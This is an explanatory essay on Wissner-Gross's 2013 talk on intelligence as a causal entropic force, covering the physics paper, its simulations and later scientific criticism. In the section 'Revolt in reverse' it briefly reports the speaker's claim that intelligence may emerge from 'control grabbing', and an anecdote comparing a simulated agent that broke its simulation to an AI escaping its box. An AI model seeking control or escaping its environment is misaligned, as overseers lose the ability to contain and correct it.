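# Alexander Wissner-Gross's talk "A new equation for intelligence" (2013)

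## The physics paper behind the talk, 2012 to April 2013

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist who trained at MIT and Harvard, gave the twelve-minute talk *A new equation for intelligence* on 17 November 2013 at TEDxBeaconStreet, an independent event in the TEDx series. He argued that intelligence is a force, F = T ∇ Sτ, that keeps as many futures open as possible. The symbols are defined exactly only in a physics paper that he and the mathematician Cameron Freer had published seven months earlier. The simulations shown in the talk illustrate the paper's theory.

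Wissner-Gross and Freer presented an early version at the American Physical Society's *APS March Meeting 2012*, held in Boston from 27 February to 2 March. In *A Thermodynamic Model for Behavioral Intelligence*, they offered a "simple, but general" model of intelligent behavior. *Physical Review Letters* received their manuscript on 24 May 2012 and a revision on 26 February 2013, and published the five-page paper, *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), on 19 April 2013. They worded its abstract a little more carefully than the conference one, describing a "potentially general" model of "adaptive behavior".

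### Entropy and entropic forces

The equation is a variation on textbook thermodynamics, which starts by describing the same thing in two ways. A microstate is a complete description of a system, such as where every molecule of a gas is and how fast it is moving. A macrostate is a coarse description that many microstates fit, such as the gas's pressure and temperature. With ten tossed coins, the exact sequence of heads and tails is the microstate, and the number of heads is the macrostate. Only one sequence gives ten heads, while 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences give five.

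Entropy measures that difference. If all the microstates are equally likely, the entropy of a macrostate is S = kB log Ω, where Ω is the number of microstates that fit it and kB, Boltzmann's constant, sets the units. If some microstates are likelier than others, the formula becomes S = −kB Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each microstate. With logarithms to base 2 and without the constant, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits, although it also has two possible outcomes. Entropy therefore depends on how many possibilities there are and how evenly the probability is spread over them.

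A system under constant random jostling drifts towards macrostates of high entropy, simply because they take in more of the possibilities. Sometimes the drift feels like a pull. Verlinde (2010), in *On the Origin of Gravity and the Laws of Newton*, the work that Wissner-Gross and Freer cite for the idea, explains it with a polymer, a long molecule made of links that can each turn freely. Every shape of the chain has the same energy, so nothing inside it acts like an ordinary spring. But far more of its shapes are crumpled than stretched, and in warm surroundings, where other molecules keep knocking the links about, a stretched chain crumples again. Anyone holding the two ends apart with tweezers has to pull against this tendency. Physicists call the pull an entropic force and write it

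F = T ∇S

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and ∇S, the gradient of the entropy, is an arrow that points in the direction in which entropy rises fastest and is longer the faster it rises. Verlinde gives two marks by which to recognize such a force: it points towards higher entropy, and it grows in proportion to the temperature. There is no special field behind it. The F in this equation is shorthand for the combined effect of a great many ordinary collisions, all of them happening now.

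### From states to whole paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the form of the equation but changed what S measures. An ordinary entropic force follows the entropy of the moment, "greedily" as they put it, and they wanted one that would take account of everything up to some future time. They had precedents in mind from several fields. For example, cosmologists had used entropy production as a proxy for where intelligent observers are likely to exist, and programs for the board game Go had begun to beat human opponents by what the paper described as maximizing the game states still accessible to them.

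In their version, a microstate is one complete path that the system could take from its present state up to a time horizon, τ. Two paths belong to the same macrostate if they start from the same state. Unlike the usual macrostate of a gas, which doesn't specify its exact present state, this macrostate specifies the present exactly and leaves only the future open.

The causal path entropy of a macrostate X is then

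Sc(X, τ) = −kB ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

In this formula x(0) is the present state and x(t) is a path leading out of it. Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system takes that path, given where it starts and allowing for everything its surroundings might do in the meantime. The symbols ∫ and Dx(t) are an instruction to add up over all possible paths, and ln is the natural logarithm. It is the p log p formula again, with paths where the coin sequences were. The causal entropic force follows as

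F(X0, τ) = Tc ∇X Sc(X, τ), taken at X = X0

where X0 is the state the system is in now and ∇X asks how the path entropy would change if that state were slightly different. Tc is the causal path temperature. No thermometer could read it: it is a number that sets how strongly the force pushes. Apart from Tc and τ the force has no free parameters.

In a simple example of the arithmetic, a walker starts on one of five cells in a row and takes two steps, each to a neighboring cell chosen at random with equal probability. From an end cell, it has only one possible move.

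| Starting cell | Possible paths and their probabilities | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (end) | 1-2-1 (1/2), 1-2-3 (1/2) | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2-1-2 (1/2), 2-3-2 (1/4), 2-3-4 (1/4) | 1.5 bits |
| 3 (middle) | 3-2-1, 3-2-3, 3-4-3, 3-4-5 (1/4 each) | 2 bits |

Entropy is lower when the paths are not equally likely. Three equally likely paths would give cell 2 almost 1.6 bits, but one of the three has half the probability, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Cells 4 and 5 mirror cells 2 and 1, so the entropy rises by half a bit per cell towards the middle from both sides, and the force points the same way. On the middle cell the two sides cancel and the force on the walker is zero.

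Wissner-Gross and Freer name three cases in which the force vanishes, and a small change to the row of cells reproduces each one. Joining the ends into a ring gives every cell four equally likely paths, or 2 bits of path entropy, so no direction leads to higher entropy. The paper calls such dynamics translationally symmetric, meaning that the rules of motion are the same at every position. Only a wall or an obstacle gives the force a direction. The second case is a time horizon of zero, which leaves no time to move, so every starting cell has the same path entropy. The third is full determinism, in which a fixed rule settles every move, so each cell has one possible future and a path entropy of zero.

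As that third case shows, the many futures of the paper's mechanical systems come from heat. The surroundings are a heat reservoir at temperature Tr, which at short intervals gives random kicks to the parts of the system on which the force will act. The paper works out the path probabilities from an equation for how those parts move. The equation includes friction, the random kicks and the system's ordinary internal forces, but has no term for the causal entropic force itself or for a decision. The sum therefore covers the futures a system might reach through random kicks, although the talk calls the same quantity "future freedom of action".

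From these assumptions the paper derives a more usable form of the force on each forced coordinate j:

Fj(X0, τ) = −(2Tc/Tr) ∫ fj(0) Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

The new symbol, fj(0), is the first random kick. The later part of a path depends on where the first short step ends, so shifting the starting point a little changes only the odds of that first step. Those odds follow a bell curve, and for a bell curve the change is proportional to the first kick. The gradient can therefore be calculated as a weighted average over futures from a single starting point, without comparing whole sets of futures from neighboring ones. The force pushes in the average direction of all possible first kicks, and a kick counts for more when the long-term paths that follow it are more diverse. This diversity is measured over every moving part of the system, including parts on which the force does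 not act, and all of the more striking simulations depend on this.

### The four simulations

In each simulation, Wissner-Gross and Freer took a simple mechanical system and added the causal entropic force to selected parts of it. The simulations showed what the system would do if something pushed it towards more diverse futures. They were not a search for such a force in nature, where nobody had observed one. A real cart with a pole dangling from it does not start to swing the pole upright. Within days of publication, Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) noted that the models are "descriptive rather than explanatory" and give no evidence that a force of this kind exists. Hewitt (2013), in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, ran a picture of the upright pole with a caption that credits "a modified version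 of thermodynamics". That description is fair as long as readers understand that Wissner-Gross and Freer made the modification themselves.

The first system was a particle in a two-dimensional box, with the force acting on its motion in both directions. The particle moved to the center and stayed near it. As in the five-cell row, the center is the place farthest from all the walls, so random motion starting there has the greatest variety of paths to follow. The paper compares this with plain diffusion, in which the particle's average position also moves gradually towards the center, but its most likely position remains where it began.

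The next system was a cart with a pole hinged to it, a standard problem in control engineering. The force acted only on the cart. The pole began by hanging straight down, and the cart swung it up and then kept it balanced, with small wobbles that reminded the two researchers of the way people sway when they stand still. They argue that an upright pole needs little energy to reach any other angle, so more paths lead out of that position than out of any other. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) adds that the futures that begin with an upright pole include the ones in which the cart lets it fall. A pole whirling round and round also passes through every angle, but according to the paper it has fewer paths open to it, because its preferred direction of spin limits the variety of angular momenta it can reach, and paths that differ in momentum count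 as different paths.

This is probably the cleanest of the four results, because the force acts on one object and the interesting behavior appears in another. Earlier work had shown that random shaking can help keep an upright pole from falling. Here the prospect of future shaking also brings the pole upright. The comparison with human walking is weaker. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the system partly because engineers and biologists use it as a model of two-legged locomotion, but Hewitt thought it more relevant to programming walking robots than to explaining how human ancestors came to walk.

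The other two systems imitate tests that psychologists give to animals. The paper takes both from the theory of the "cognitive niche", which holds that humans owe their success to a set of mental traits, including tool use and cooperation, that let them adapt faster than they could through natural selection.

The tool-use simulation was modeled on an experiment in which a chimpanzee or a crow has to use one object to get another that is out of reach. A large disk stood for the animal. A small disk, the potential tool, lay outside a tube, and a second small disk, the object of interest, rested inside it. The tube was too narrow for the large disk to enter. With the force acting on it, the large disk ran into the first small disk and sent it into the tube, where it knocked the second one loose. The large disk could then push the freed disk around in what the paper calls "a sort of 'play'".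 Path entropy counts the possible paths of every part of the scene, and a loose disk has many more than one stuck in a tube, so freeing the disk raises the total. The large disk had no instruction to fetch anything, but the scene contained very little besides the tool, the tube and the prize, so there were few other ways to raise the path entropy.

In the cooperation puzzle, the most elaborate, two disks sat in separate compartments, each with a light disk as a handle. A string joined the two handles and passed round a horizontal bar that could move up and down. The bar carried a third disk, out of reach of the first two. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling both ends of the string at once moved the bar much more strongly than pulling one end, or pulling the two at different times. They also started the two disks from unequal positions, so that whichever disk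 began too early risked pulling the string away from the other. A separate causal entropic force acted on each disk. The two disks first lined up with each other, then pushed down on their handles together, brought the third disk within reach and began knocking it about. The puzzle was based on experiments with chimpanzees, elephants and rooks, which are birds of the crow family.

If the general formula applies here as it does elsewhere in the paper, each disk's force is calculated from the paths of everything in the scene, including the other disk. Both forces then act to increase the same quantity, so neither disk loses anything by helping the other. The simulation is good evidence that a force of this kind can produce precise joint timing without any signal between the parties. It does not test cooperation between parties with different goals, which is a harder problem.

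The behavior appears only for some settings of the two parameters. Wissner-Gross and Freer report two conditions that held in all four systems. First, the characteristic energy of the force, kB times Tc, had to be larger than the energy of the system's own dynamics, which for the cart and pole is the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. Second, the horizon τ had to be longer than the system's natural time scale, which for the pole is the time it needs to swing through a half circle under gravity. The row of cells shows the effect of a short horizon. With one step instead of two, the end cells have 0 bits and all three inner cells have 1 bit. The force would still push a walker off the end cell, but it would not favor the middle cell over the cells beside it.

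### How far the paper claims to go

Wissner-Gross and Freer believed these were the first cases in which "a simple physical process" alone had passed such animal tests. Their software, Entropica, received a model of each scene but no goal specific to it. They concluded, tentatively, that causal entropic forces might serve as a "general—and potentially universal—thermodynamic model for adaptive behavior". They suggested that adaptive behavior could arise where "physical agents" act to maximize the diversity of paths open to their world. Such an agent would carry a learned model of its surroundings, use it to generate a random sample of possible futures, and estimate the direction of the force from that sample. Being ready for many futures might help the agent survive.

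On this reading, an agent calculates the force and then acts on it, much as a chess player acts on an estimate of a position. This requires no new physics and largely answers the objection that no one has ever measured a causal entropic force. But the reading fits poorly with another passage in the same paper, which says that the force can "be treated as a real microscopic force" acting directly on the parts of a system. The simulations cannot show which reading is right, since in both cases the program would compute the same push and apply it to the same disk. The choice matters a good deal for what the theory explains, because an agent that computes the force already has a model of the world and the means to search it, which many people would say make up most of intelligence.

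Near its end, the paper lists uses in other fields, with a sentence on each and no details worked out. They include a definition of wealth in terms of path entropy and measures of how adaptive a system is, on any scale from single molecules to planetary ecosystems. The paper claims only "a first step" towards a formal link between intelligence and the maximization of entropy, and it does not define intelligence. Wissner-Gross was less cautious when he told Inside Science on the day of publication, "We basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence."

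## What the talk said, November 2013

Seven months after the paper appeared, Wissner-Gross presented the theory to a general audience. TEDx put the recording on YouTube on 5 December 2013 as *An equation for intelligence*. TED's editors then chose the talk for their own site and published a version about half a minute shorter on 6 February 2014. An undated copy of TED's page for the talk shows 2,098,891 views. In May 2026, Wissner-Gross's website listed over 2 million views in 27 languages for his TED "talks", in the plural, so that figure may include other talks.

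### Submarines and asteroids

Wissner-Gross began with the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a machine can think is about as interesting as asking whether a submarine can swim. Dijkstra (1984) was a little harsher in *The threats to computing science*, where he called the question "about as relevant" and complained that founders of the field such as Alan Turing had confused everybody about its subject. Wissner-Gross said that people could build machines that swim and fly only once they understood the physical mechanisms of swimming and flight, so he had set out to find the physical mechanism of intelligence.

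This is a reasonable motive for research, but it doesn't answer Dijkstra. Engineers worked out how hulls float and propellers push without having to decide whether a submarine swims, which was his point. The comparison also gives no reason to expect a single mechanism, since balloons and airplanes both fly but stay up for different reasons.

Wissner-Gross then described a thought experiment. Aliens watch the Earth through telescopes for millions of years, unaware that anything intelligent lives there. They see asteroids hit the planet until about the year 2000, after which asteroids on a collision course swerve away or blow up before they arrive. The aliens would need a physical theory to explain the change, and Wissner-Gross claimed that their problem is the same as understanding the physical nature of intelligence.

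The story makes it plausible that intelligence leaves traces an outsider could measure, but it doesn't favor Wissner-Gross's theory over a simpler one. He explained the deflections by saying that "we're trying to save ourselves", and aliens who assumed only that something on Earth protects itself would predict the same deflections. To choose between the theories, they would have to watch a case in which staying safe and keeping options open require different actions, and he didn't offer one.

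### The hints from other sciences

Wissner-Gross said that work in cosmology, the game of Go and robotics had pointed him towards one underlying mechanism. His example from cosmology was that the universe appears finely tuned for intelligence and for states that "maximize the diversity of possible futures". In an April 2013 interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he had named the physicist Raphael Bousso's work as part of his inspiration. Bousso proposed that universes that produce a lot of entropy over their lifetimes tend to have properties that suit intelligent life.

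But Bousso and his colleagues used entropy production as a proxy for observers, as Wissner-Gross and Freer put it, assuming that the two would rise and fall together. Even if they do, that would not show that producing entropy makes anything intelligent, because the reason could be that living things need usable energy and produce entropy when they use it.

Wissner-Gross said briefly that recent techniques for planning a robot's movements maximize its future freedom of action "in order to accomplish complex tasks". He named none of these techniques, and the paper's opening survey of other fields includes geoscience but not robotics. As he described them, the techniques use freedom of action as a means to accomplish tasks that engineers have already chosen.

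Wissner-Gross's most concrete hint was the game of Go. A player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and the search methods used to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 did not work well for Go. Programs had nevertheless begun to win, and he said the best of them "try to maximize future options".

The paper's source for this is *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 survey by Gelly, Kocsis, Schoenauer and colleagues that describes the technique, Monte Carlo tree search, in detail. To judge a move, the program plays out many partly random games that begin with it. The move's value is W/N, where N is the number of those games and W is their total reward. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, W/N is the fraction of games won. The program then concentrates on the moves that have scored well so far, with a bonus for moves it has hardly tried, and repeats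 the process until time runs out.

Wissner-Gross had described this accurately in April, when he told io9 that the best move is the one that "preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins". That fraction is different from the number of options. Suppose one move leaves 40 equally likely continuations, of which 10 are wins, and another leaves 10, of which 9 are wins. The first move has the higher path entropy, 5.3 bits against 3.3, but a Go program would choose the second because it wins 90% of the time rather than 25%. The program needs a definition of winning before it can search. If its programmers told it to lose instead, it would choose the first move, although the path entropies would be the same as before.

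The comparison still has some merit. Gelly and colleagues point out that real opponents make mistakes, so it helps to steer towards positions "with many available winning strategies". A program that does this keeps its options open, though only the winning ones.

### The equation and the Entropica video

Wissner-Gross then said he believed there is a single equation for intelligence and showed F = T ∇ Sτ. He called it probably the closest thing to an E = mc² for intelligence that he had seen. He explained in *An equation for intelligence* that F is intelligence, a force that acts to maximize future freedom of action, and summarized the idea as "intelligence doesn't like to get trapped." The other symbols mean the same as in the paper, which writes T and S as Tc and Sc.

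The talk goes well beyond the paper, which offered a potentially general model of adaptive behavior and did not define intelligence. The talk defines intelligence as the force F. Taken literally, this has odd results. In the row of five cells, the force on the middle cell is zero, so a walker in the best position would have no intelligence, while one stuck against the wall would have some. A more charitable reading is that intelligence is the tendency to move in the direction of the force. Even then, the equation provides no way to measure that tendency in a person or a crow.

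The comparison with Einstein's equation is also generous. Physicists can measure energy and mass separately and check that they match, but nobody can do this for the causal entropic force, because the right-hand side of the equation defines it and whoever runs the simulation picks T and τ. Only the further claim that intelligent creatures behave as if such a force were pushing them could turn out to be false.

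Wissner-Gross asked, "How predictive is it?" and answered with a narrated video of Entropica. The narrator said that the software had passed several animal intelligence tests, played human games and even earned money trading stocks, all without instructions to do so. Seven demonstrations followed, fewer than half of them from the paper.

| Demonstration in the video | In the 2013 paper? | Uses the narrator suggested |
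|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Yes | Humanoid robots, assistive technology |
| Using a small disk as a tool | Yes | Manufacturing, agriculture |
| Two disks pulling a string together | Yes | Economic planning |
| Playing Pong against itself | No | Gaming |
| Keeping a social network connected as friends lose touch | No | Health care, energy, intelligence |
| Steering a fleet of ships, which finds the Panama Canal | No | Autonomous defense, logistics, transportation |
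| Trading a simulated stock | No | Finance, insurance |

For the last four, neither the talk nor the paper explains what the force acted on, how far ahead the program looked or what counted as a different future. These choices can decide the result. For example, if two futures count as different whenever the trader's bank balance is different, a rich trader has far more possible futures than a bankrupt one. A program that maximizes path entropy would then try to get rich, mostly because of how the scene was described, even though nobody had specified profit as a goal.

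The claim about earning money deserves particular caution. The video showed a "simulated range traded stock", whose price moves up and down between a floor and a ceiling, and Entropica found the strategy of buying low and selling high. Any rule that buys near the floor makes a profit in such a market, but in a real market the price can fall below the floor. The Pong demonstration is limited in a similar way. Entropica played both sides, so keeping the ball in play would have been enough to look successful, and it never faced an opponent that was trying to beat it.

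The narrator also emphasized that "we never gave Entropica a goal". Nobody told the program to balance a pole, but it was maximizing a quantity its designers had chosen. Most engineers would call that a goal, though an unusually general one.

### Revolt in reverse

After the video, Wissner-Gross described what he called "a profound irony". Ever since *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", people had imagined that machines would first become intelligent and then try to take over the world. He suggested that this story of "cybernetic revolt" might have the order backwards. The urge to take control of all possible futures would be more fundamental than intelligence, and general intelligence might emerge from "this sort of control grabbing".

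He had told io9 the same thing in April, and added that in an early version of the balancing experiment, an agent on a pogo stick had found a way to "break" the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular rhythm. He compared this to an AI trying to escape from its box. A more ordinary explanation is that a program that looks for unusual futures will sometimes find a bug.

By this point in the talk, Wissner-Gross had moved from "freedom of action" to "control", but the equation measures only the diversity of possible futures. The particle has the widest range of futures when it is at the center of its box, yet random kicks produce all of them and the particle controls none. An agent that chooses its own moves might well gain control by keeping its options open, but that would depend on its abilities, which T, S and τ do not describe.

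### Where goals come from

People often asked Wissner-Gross how an agent that only keeps its options open could pursue a goal. He replied that a goal is like a tunnel, "a bottleneck in your future path space", that someone goes through to reach many different things on the other side. Similarly, an investor ties up money now to have more later.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a room offers two equally likely moves at every step, which is 1 bit of path entropy per step. A one-way tunnel leads from the room to a hall with four equally likely moves, or 2 bits, at every step. The tunnel takes three steps, with only one possible move at each. Over five steps, staying in the room gives 5 bits and taking the tunnel gives 4. Over seven steps, the room gives 7 bits and the tunnel gives 8. With a long enough time horizon, the agent therefore gives up options for a while and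 heads for the tunnel as though getting through it were its goal. The argument is sound within its limits and explains a good deal of ordinary behavior, such as saving money or studying for an exam.

However, the theory yields only goals that are means to something else, never a final goal that the agent wants for its own sake. If somebody bricks up the far end of the tunnel, the agent no longer has a reason to go in. When the agent does reach the hall, its only reason under the theory to prefer one action over another is that some actions lead to more options.

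The full recording has a chess example that makes this clearer, though it is missing from the transcript of TED's shorter version on Amara, a subtitling website. Wissner-Gross said a player tries to win for the sake of "worldly goods and accomplishments outside of that game". He had to appeal to rewards outside the game because checkmate leaves no further moves. An agent that cared only about the variety of positions still to come would prefer to keep playing. So the theory can explain why a professional playing for prize money wants to win, but it has trouble explaining why someone who plays alone against a computer and tells nobody still wants to.

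Wissner-Gross could accept all this and reply that freedom of action is the only final goal, and that every other goal is a tunnel leading to more options later. That position is consistent, but he would have to find the hidden options in every case where people knowingly use theirs up, such as a novelist who spends the last weeks of a terminal illness finishing a book.

### One sentence for posterity

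Wissner-Gross ended the talk by adapting a question from Richard Feynman. In *Atoms in Motion*, the opening lecture of his Caltech physics course, Feynman (1963) asked which single sentence should survive if a cataclysm destroyed all other scientific knowledge. He wanted the one with "the most information in the fewest words", and chose the statement that all things are made of atoms (Do the Math's *Feynman's Sentence*, 2026, reprints the passage). To help our descendants build artificial intelligence or understand human intelligence, Wissner-Gross would pass on the statement that intelligence is best seen as a physical process that tries to keep its options open and to "avoid constraints in its own future".

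Descendants who tried to build something from this sentence would know what their machine should maximize. They would still have to work out how it could learn about its surroundings and search through possible futures, though the paper suggests learned models and random sampling for this. They would also be better off ignoring the words "its own", because if the force in the tool-use simulation had counted only the large disk's own future paths, it would have pulled the disk towards the tube much less strongly.

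## How scientists judged the theory, 2013 to 2026

Most of the published criticism appeared in spring 2013, half a year before the talk, and addressed the physics paper or a promotional video for the Entropica software. Wissner-Gross made much the same claims for the software at TEDxBeaconStreet, so the objections to the video also apply to the talk. The most serious technical objection, which concerns the paper's mathematics, came in December 2013, a month after the talk.

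### First reactions

Inside Science quoted two outside researchers on the day the paper was published. Simon DeDeo, who studied biological and social systems at the Santa Fe Institute, called the paper "provocative" and "not science as usual". He thought it was an honest attempt at very big questions, and suggested checking whether Wikipedia, as a system, behaves as the theory predicts. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming who used simulated natural selection to evolve robots, found the results impressive and wanted to understand the mechanism better. He also had reservations, but said they might come from differences in jargon between fields. Both men sound curious but unconvinced. Wissner-Gross admitted that his phrase "grand unified theory of intelligence" sounded "perhaps impossibly ambitious".

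In *Stuck in the middle again*, the science writer Philip Ball (2013) described his dispute with two harsher critics, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis, who had attacked the work in The New Yorker. By Ball's account, they objected that the physics was "made up", since real particles show no sign of looking ahead. Ball had conceded as much in a friendly article that April, writing that the researchers "just imposed that property" on their disks, though he added that natural selection might favor creatures able to capture more of the future.

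Ball defended the paper by saying that physicists often ask "what if" a system obeyed some other rule and work out the consequences, partly to learn which features of the real rules matter. He also thought this rule had good precedents, such as the sums over all possible paths that physicists use to calculate how light travels. This is a fair defense of publishing the paper, but a "what if" calculation can only show what would follow from a rule, not whether any animal follows it.

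Ball quoted and largely accepted Davis's kinder explanation of the quarrel. Davis said physicists admire an equation that produces a lot of behavior from very little, while psychologists and AI researchers want theories that explain or compute more than existing ones do, and "care very little about parsimony". The paper had little to offer by the second standard. Engineers already had several ways to balance a pole on a cart, and Wissner-Gross and Freer reported no comparison between their method and any of these.

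Ball changed his mind about the publicity after he watched the video. He asked whether Entropica had really made money or had merely done all right in a simple stock market simulation, and how its tool use could possibly help agriculture. He complained that showing live animals next to the disks implies that the model explains the animals' behavior. He still thought the paper was modest and interesting, and wasn't sure whether Wissner-Gross meant to explain animal behavior or only to imitate it.

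In *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that anyone can run a simulation like the tool-use one, see where the disks end up, and then label them a hand, a tool and a piece of food, so that the result looks like something an intelligent creature would want. This is probably unfair, because Wissner-Gross and Freer had copied the layout from experiments with chimpanzees and crows. The commenter argued more convincingly that much of the intelligence lies in choosing a quantity whose maximum happens to solve the problem. Another commenter compared Entropica to a program that plays old Nintendo games by increasing certain numbers in the console's memory, an approach that works very well for some games and badly for others.

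### Is the force zero?

Two physicists objected to the mathematics. In August 2013, Enrique Canessa wrote in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that he had published the main relations in 2004, in a simpler model of particles that form an elastic body. He set four formulas from each paper side by side, and they do look alike. However, Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory was new in using the probabilities of whole paths into the future, where Canessa had used those of a system's states.

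In *Comment* (2013), Hilbert Kappen, who works on the physics of the brain at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argued that the causal entropic force is zero under the original paper's own assumptions.

He started from a standard result about systems whose next state depends only on the present one. The entropy of a whole path is the entropy of its first step plus the average entropy of each later step:

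S(x0) = s0(x0) + Σ ⟨st(xt)⟩

Here st(xt) is the entropy of the step that the system takes from state xt at time t, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the states it might have reached by then. For the walker on five cells, a step from an end cell has 0 bits, because only one move is possible, and a step from any other cell has 1 bit. From cell 2, the first step contributes 1 bit. The second contributes 0 bits or 1 bit with equal probability, an average of 0.5 bits, so the total is 1.5 bits, the same as counting the paths gave.

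Kappen then worked out the entropy of a single step. In the paper's simulations, ordinary forces such as gravity carry the system to a definite place and a random kick moves it a little away from there. The kicks follow a bell curve, and for one moving part the entropy of a bell curve is

s = ½ log(2πν) + ½

where ν is the variance, a measure of the curve's width. The formula doesn't contain the curve's center. Gravity, springs and friction shift the center, so they have no effect on the entropy. If the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, as they are in the paper, then ν is the same everywhere and every step has the same entropy. The total is then the same for every starting state. A quantity that is the same everywhere has no gradient, so the force vanishes.

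There was a force in the row of cells only because the end cells allowed fewer moves. Suppose instead that the walker tosses a coin to go left or right, and stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. From cell 1 it can take the paths 1-1-1, 1-1-2, 1-2-1 and 1-2-3, each with probability 1/4, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Every other cell also has four equally likely paths and the same entropy, so no force pushes the walker towards the middle, even though the walls are still there.

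Kappen allowed for two exceptions. The first is absorbing walls, which end any path that hits them. Path entropy could then depend on the starting point, but the walls alone would cause the behavior. He ruled this out, saying that all the paper's examples have elastic collisions, in which a particle bounces off without losing energy. A path that bounces is a mirror image of one that would have continued through the wall, so no path is lost.

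The paper's main text is less clear. It doesn't mention elastic collisions, and Wissner-Gross and Freer write only that paths leaving the allowed region have probability zero. Both versions of the walker fit this description. In the original version, the forbidden move is removed, its probability goes to the remaining move, and the walker is pushed towards the center. In the bouncing version, the walker also stays in the row, but there is no push.

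So the result for the particle in a box might hold despite Kappen's argument, depending on how the program treated the walls. The result for the pole is harder to defend. Wissner-Gross and Freer explained the pole's behavior by the small amount of energy an upright pole needs to reach other angles, but energy makes no difference in Kappen's formula. The pole's behavior would also have to come from the edges of the allowed region, and Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't explain it that way.

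The other exception is when the paths leave out some of the moving parts, which become hidden variables. The next state then no longer depends only on the visible present state, so path entropy cannot be calculated by adding up one-step entropies. Kappen thought this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the particle or the pole. But Wissner-Gross and Freer say they measured path diversity over every moving part, which seems to rule out this explanation.

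Kappen also considered continuous time, where the path entropy does not approach a finite value as the time steps get shorter. One could replace it with a relative entropy, which measures how much the path probabilities differ from those of a reference system. This does depend on the starting state and might produce the reported force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer never specified a reference system. They don't seem to have published a reply to Kappen.

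### Attempts to repeat the simplest simulation

If Kappen is right, a faithful copy of the particle simulation with bouncing walls should fail. The GitHub user dyth has hosted an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce it since 2017. According to the project's notes from November 2024, the program moved the particle towards its most likely future position, and the particle went the wrong way. This is unsurprising, because heading for the likeliest future is close to the opposite of keeping many futures open. A revised version the following month estimated the probability of whole random walks instead, but the particle still did not move to the center, and the programmer wrote that they were not sure why.

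An anonymous programmer had more success in the undated *Notes On Entropic Forcing*, where the particle goes to the center of the box and stays near it. The program tries random actions, follows each with a random walk, and pushes the particle away from actions whose outcomes bunch together. However, it compares only where the walks end, not the routes they take, so it doesn't calculate path entropy as the paper defines it.

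Neither attempt is conclusive, since a programming mistake could also explain the failure. But the difference between them suggests how the original simulations could have worked despite Kappen's argument. A program can't list every possible path, so it has to estimate their diversity from a sample, and some estimates respond to walls when the exact entropy does not.

One such estimate comes from Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*. They scored each sampled path by its spread, the average squared distance of its points from their midpoint. For the bouncing walker's two-step paths, the average spread is 0.28 starting from an end cell, 0.33 from the cell next to it and 0.44 from the middle. A program using this measure would push the walker to the middle, although every cell has exactly 2 bits of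 path entropy.

If Wissner-Gross and Freer's program did something similar, their simulations are sound but their explanation needs changing. The particle would move to where it has the most room, and the pole to where the sampled motions range most widely. Room to move is a sensible goal for an animal or a robot, and arguably closer to what Wissner-Gross meant in the talk by future freedom of action. But it is not the entropy in the equation, and the link with thermodynamics would be much weaker.

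### From single agents to crowds

Several researchers used the idea to model groups. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, started with agents who must choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but the agents don't know which is which. If all five final options are equally likely for each agent, about four fifths of the group will go through the door with four options. Mann and Garnett averaged over the two possible arrangements and found a strong tendency to stick together. For eight agents, their formula gives about a 17% chance that all of them choose the same door, compared with under 1% if each tossed a coin. Sticking together doesn't make the group more likely to find the door with four options, since no agent has any information about it.

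They then let each door lead to an unknown, branching number of later choices. When A agents have already gone through the first door and B through the second, the next one picks the first with probability

(A + 1) / (A + B + 2)

With three agents behind the first door and one behind the second, the next agent has a two-thirds probability of choosing the first. The rule is a form of Weber's law, by which people and animals respond to proportions rather than absolute amounts. Mann and Garnett cite studies that found such responses in insects, fish and people, and others that found sharper responses. They ran no new experiment, but their model makes a prediction that biologists can check.

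Their model still counts possible futures but drops the claim that intelligence is a drive to have more of them. They saw "no clear reason" why an animal or a person would want greater entropy over future paths. In their version, the entropy describes an observer's ignorance of what the agents will do later, and evolution may have produced social rules that happen to fit it. They also gave all available paths equal probability, while Wissner-Gross and Freer calculated unequal probabilities from random kicks.

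Hornischer and colleagues stayed closer to the original and applied the force itself. They simulated up to 800 disk-shaped agents on a square 80 disk diameters wide. Each agent sampled random paths it might take, with the other agents as obstacles, and the force pushed it towards the more spread-out ones. The crowd's behavior depended on how far these paths reached. At 0.8 diameters the agents stayed scattered, and at 3.2 they formed short chains. The chains grew into a labyrinth at 5.6 and, by about 10, into a pattern of cells with open spaces inside. The change began when the sampled paths were about as long as the distance between neighbors.

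This shows that the force can organize a crowd without a leader or a rule that its members line up. It is weaker evidence about living creatures, because the team didn't compare the patterns with any real herd or swarm. In their 2017 manuscript, they wrote that they "prove" a "universal physical mechanism" behind collective organization. In *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents* (2019), they described "a minimal model" and dropped the word "intelligence" from the title.

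*Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023) shows that a similar rule can produce flocks. Each agent turns in whichever direction maximizes the entropy of its future paths over the states of its surroundings, and the group ends up moving in the same direction. A little random noise makes the flock more orderly, but stronger noise breaks it up. The noise can be added to the agents' movements or to their forecasts of what the others will do.

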